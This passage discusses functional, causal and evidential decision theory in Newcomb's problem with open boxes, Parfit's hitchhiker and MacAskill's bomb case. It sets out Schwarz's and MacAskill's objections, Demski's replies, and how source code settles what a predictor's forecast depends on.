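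Yudkowsky and Soares assume that evidential decision theory ignores any act with probability zero. On that assumption, an agent facing a perfect predictor takes one box when it sees a full one, because that is the only act left to consider. The predictor foresees this and fills the box, so the agent gets $1,000,000. If the predictor's error rate rises from zero to one in a million, the agent takes both boxes and its expected payoff falls to $1,001.

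Schwarz rejects this treatment in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on a referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Many writers have argued that an act with probability zero can still have a defined value, and Schwarz sees no reason to rank any number above an undefined value. If the agent believes what it sees and values taking both boxes at $1,001,000 even when *e* = 0, the advice is still to take both, and the agent gets $1,000 from the perfect predictor.

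Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, accepts that the value is undefined but considers the case unrealistic. Even an agent that has inspected its own decision process can't be certain what it will do, because the process may change slightly before it runs. The predictor can't be perfect on real hardware either, so in practice *te* is above zero and the theory recommends taking both boxes.

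A small error rate gives taking both boxes a value, but that value comes entirely from games in which the predictor was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares use another example to show how badly an agent can choose when it values an action by rare errors. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it take the other amount instead, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. An evidential agent that almost always takes the $1 regards taking the $100 as a sign that a cosmic ray has hit it. It therefore expects to lose $900 by taking the $100, so it takes the $1.

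All this assumes the agent knows the boxes are real. If the agent might be the predictor's simulation, it can see "full" and take both boxes even when the predictor is perfect, and it has the same causal reason to one-box as it does with closed boxes.

### Choosing a policy before the predictor acts

Now compare the two policies before the predictor has filled or emptied anything. Let *a* be the accuracy of the forecast of what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Both policies take the $1,000 when the large box is empty, because that choice has no influence on the forecast. An agent that one-boxes when the box is full has an expected payoff of

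1,000,000*a* + 1,000(1 − *a*) = 999,000*a* + 1,000.

An agent that always takes both has an expected payoff of

1,000*a* + 1,001,000(1 − *a*) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*a*.

The first is higher when 1,999,000*a* > 1,000,000, so the break-even accuracy is about 0.50025. This is slightly below the 0.5005 for closed boxes, because a one-boxer whom the predictor has misjudged can see that the large box is empty and take the $1,000 instead.

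| Accuracy | One-box when full | Always take both | Evidential advice on seeing a full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,500 | $501,000 | Take both |
| 60% | $600,400 | $401,000 | Take both |
| 90% | $900,100 | $101,000 | Take both |
| 99% | $990,010 | $11,000 | Take both |
| 99.9999% | $999,999 | $1,001 | Take both |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Undefined |

The payoffs of both policies change smoothly as the predictor's accuracy rises to 100%, so a predictor that is right 99.9999% of the time is almost as good as a perfect one for an agent choosing a policy. The difference between the two predictors matters only when the agent evaluates the later act evidentially.

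Functional decision theory recommends the first policy, even after the agent sees that the box is full. The agent considers what would follow if its procedure returned "two boxes" on the input "full". It concludes that the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty, so the agent leaves the $1,000 behind.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people find it absurd to leave $1,000 behind when the million is already there. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city in exchange for $1,000 that the agent will withdraw there. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

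In the city, paying only makes the agent poorer, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend keeping the money. An agent that follows either theory and knows what it will do can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave it in the desert.

The lift corresponds to the full box, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000. If dying counts as $0, an agent left in the desert gets $0, one that gets the lift and pays gets $999,000, and one that gets the lift and doesn't pay gets $1,000,000. Each outcome is $1,000 less than the matching one with open boxes, so the break-even accuracy is again about 0.50025. At 99% accuracy, a policy of paying is worth $989,010 on average, and a policy of not paying is worth $10,000.

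Some philosophers would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this may be because people picture dying in the desert in the first case and leaving money behind in the second, or because cheating a rescuer seems immoral. They argue that intuitions deserve little trust when they depend so much on how a problem is described. But someone could pay the driver out of gratitude or to keep a promise, without having any view about predictors.

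*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* uses the hitchhiker problem to show what a small error rate changes. Suppose the driver draws a number from 1 to 10,000, gives everyone a lift if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. An agent that never pays can now reach the city, so we can ask whether it acts rationally there without describing an impossible event. The post doesn't assume that the answer carries over to a perfect driver, because an agent might reasonably treat the two drivers differently.

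### Does the better policy make the later act rational?

Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent should leave the $1,000 even when both boxes are open. They argue that an agent following causal or evidential decision theory would want to commit to this if it knew in advance that it would face open boxes. If the commitment is rational, they argue, so is acting as though one had made it, which saves the expense of arranging it. They also object that evidential agents would pay to be unable to see the boxes. With a 99% accurate predictor, such an agent expects $990,000 if it chooses blindfolded and the predictor knows this, but only $11,000 if it can look. They consider their most important argument to be that agents who follow functional decision theory end up with more money.

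Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents are compared. Suppose 1,000 agents follow each policy and the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

| Policy | See a full box | See an empty box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box when full | 990 agents, $1,000,000 each | 10 agents, $1,000 each | $990,010 |
| Always take both | 10 agents, $1,001,000 each | 990 agents, $1,000 each | $11,000 |

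Agents who see a full box and take both are $1,000 richer than those who see a full box and take only one. Agents who see an empty box all get the same amount. One-boxers have a higher average entirely because they see a full box more often, and an agent already looking at a full box can no longer choose how often that happens. Schwarz makes the same point about someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. It would have been better to be someone nobody blackmails, but that isn't one of the person's options.

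A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the cases in which causal decision theory does better are impossible if the predictor is perfect, and rare if it is only reliable. Schwarz replied that the examples are possible because they all involve fallible predictors, but conceded that selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better on average across a population. Schwarz still prefers to test a theory by its results in many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, but admits to having no proof that this is the right test.

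Schwarz also doubts that functional decision theory always leads to the better life. His example is someone who would be miserable with children, and whose father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, this person would probably never have been born. The theory therefore recommends having children, which makes its followers miserable, unlike followers of causal decision theory.

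In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will kill the agent painfully, and the right box is empty and costs $100. A predictor simulated the agent long ago and put the bomb in the left box only if it forecast that the agent would choose the right box. It errs once in a trillion trillion forecasts. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, even though the agent can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must tell an agent that is certain of the payoffs to choose the option with the highest one.

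Before the forecast, the policy of taking the left box has the higher expected payoff unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶, because it saves $100 almost every time and kills the agent once in 10²⁴ games. In the comments, Abram Demski compares an agent that regrets the policy on seeing the bomb to a gambler who decides that a bet at excellent odds was foolish because he lost it.

MacAskill objects to judging choices by earlier probabilities. Someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both kinds and prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski agrees that they should choose hummus, because the best policy in advance was to choose whichever turned out to taste better. Using new information is usually the best policy, but the bomb case is different because the predictor's action depends on how the agent would respond to the information.

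Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, the agent can take the left box when there is no bomb and the right box when there is one, so even the best policy chosen in advance doesn't require dying. The difficulty arises only if the simulated agent sees the bomb too. `play_open` does specify what the simulated agent sees, since the predictor always supplies the input "full".

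Both critics can accept that some one-boxing agents are worth building. MacAskill suggests assessing acts and dispositions separately, so that taking both boxes can be the right act even if leaving the $1,000 is the right disposition. Schwarz would rather give a causal agent different desires, such as enough pride to refuse a blackmailer. That agent would still take both boxes, but Schwarz thinks problems like Newcomb's hardly ever arise. But a programmer who has to submit an agent to `play_open` does face one, and a program that one-boxes on "full" earns more.

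Defenders often reply that followers of any theory lose if someone sets out to punish them, so only "fair" problems count. A participant in the discussion of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) makes this argument and counts Parfit's hitchhiker as fair. Schwarz objects that no neutral definition of fairness exists. A causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the payoff depends on the box's contents, which the agent can't control. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse and proposes that the theory is really about commitment.

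### Forecasts from a procedure and forecasts from nationality

Functional decision theory's recommendation also depends on how the predictor works. The theory recommends one-boxing if the forecast depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure, rather than merely correlating with it statistically. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) calls this kind of dependence subjunctive.

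MacAskill describes a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. This predictor doesn't run or represent anyone's decision procedure, so functional decision theory apparently recommends two-boxing. MacAskill thinks most practical ways of predicting people are like this. If so, the theory recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

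The example is less damaging if agents know their own nationality. Suppose 90% of Scots one-box and 90% of the English two-box, so the predictor is 90% accurate. A Scot who knows the rule knows that the box is full whatever they do. The forecast is right about every Scottish one-boxer and wrong about every Scottish two-boxer, so the average of the two accuracies is 50%, below Lewis's threshold. Evidential decision theory then recommends two-boxing too. The theories disagree only if the agent doesn't know which sign the predictor uses, in which case evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing at 90% accuracy and functional decision theory recommends two-boxing.

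Demski is willing to accept two-boxing against such crude predictors, but adds that the prediction may still depend somewhat on the agent's choice. For example, perhaps a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it shaped how they and the agent reason about the boxes. If the agent's reasoning had led to the other choice, theirs might have too, and the predictor's statistics would have been slightly different.

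MacAskill's deeper objection is that no sharp line separates the two kinds of predictor. In one case, a brain lesion makes people one-box and also, by some physical process, puts money in the box. This is a mere correlation, so functional decision theory recommends two-boxing. In another case, a person examines the agent's brain and adds the money if they see the lesion. That looks like prediction, so the theory presumably recommends one-boxing. In the cases between these, the person only partly understands what they are doing, and somewhere in that range a tiny physical change must reverse the theory's recommendation.

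Demski replies that every theory based on expected payoffs has such switching points, since a tiny change can make one act slightly better than another. This reply works if the agent is merely unsure whether the predictor computes its procedure. By the calculation for faulty computers, the agent should then one-box if it thinks the probability that the predictor does so is above 0.001. At exactly 0.001, the two choices have the same expected payoff, so the agent loses nothing by switching.

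But MacAskill denies that there is always a fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one doesn't, and none where an ordinary one does. The two run different algorithms if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same algorithm if it means the opposite abroad. MacAskill concludes that the algorithm depends on how people interpret the object's outputs. Demski thinks that anyone who explains minds as computations needs facts about which algorithm an object runs anyway, but agrees that nobody has a satisfactory account of them.

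### What source code settles

Much of this objection does not apply to programs whose source code is available. The rules of `play_open` define what "one box" means by attaching a payoff to it, and the predictor and the game call the same source code, so there is no unfamiliar notation to interpret.

Code also makes it possible to test what a forecast depends on. Suppose two predictors are each right about 90% of submitted programs. One runs the program but sometimes makes mistakes, and the other looks up what the programmer's earlier programs did. If someone edits the program so that it makes the opposite choice, the first predictor's forecast will usually change and the second's won't. This difference matters even to a programmer who follows causal decision theory, because a one-boxer earns far more on average with the first predictor, while a two-boxer earns $1,000 more with the second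 whatever the forecast, apart from any harm to the programmer's reputation.

Other predictors fall between these two in how much their predictions depend on the agent's choice. One that counts keywords responds to some edits that change the choice but not to others. Language models that read code are much closer to the first of the two, since the better ones still predict well when the names in a program are scrambled.

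The test doesn't fully capture what an agent must imagine under functional decision theory. Editing a program produces a different program, whereas the agent has to suppose that its own procedure gives a different output on the same input, which is mathematically impossible. Schwarz points out that there is no good account of how to reason from such a supposition. For example, it is unclear whether the procedure's answers to other problems would stay the same if its answer to one problem were different. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out these dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

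Schwarz's question has a practical counterpart when someone edits a program. Changing a line that only handles open boxes affects nothing else, but changing a routine that the program uses for every decision affects its other decisions too. A neural network has no separate line for open boxes, so retraining it to make the opposite choice would probably change other behaviour. If the forecast then changed, a tester couldn't easily tell which difference the predictor had responded to.
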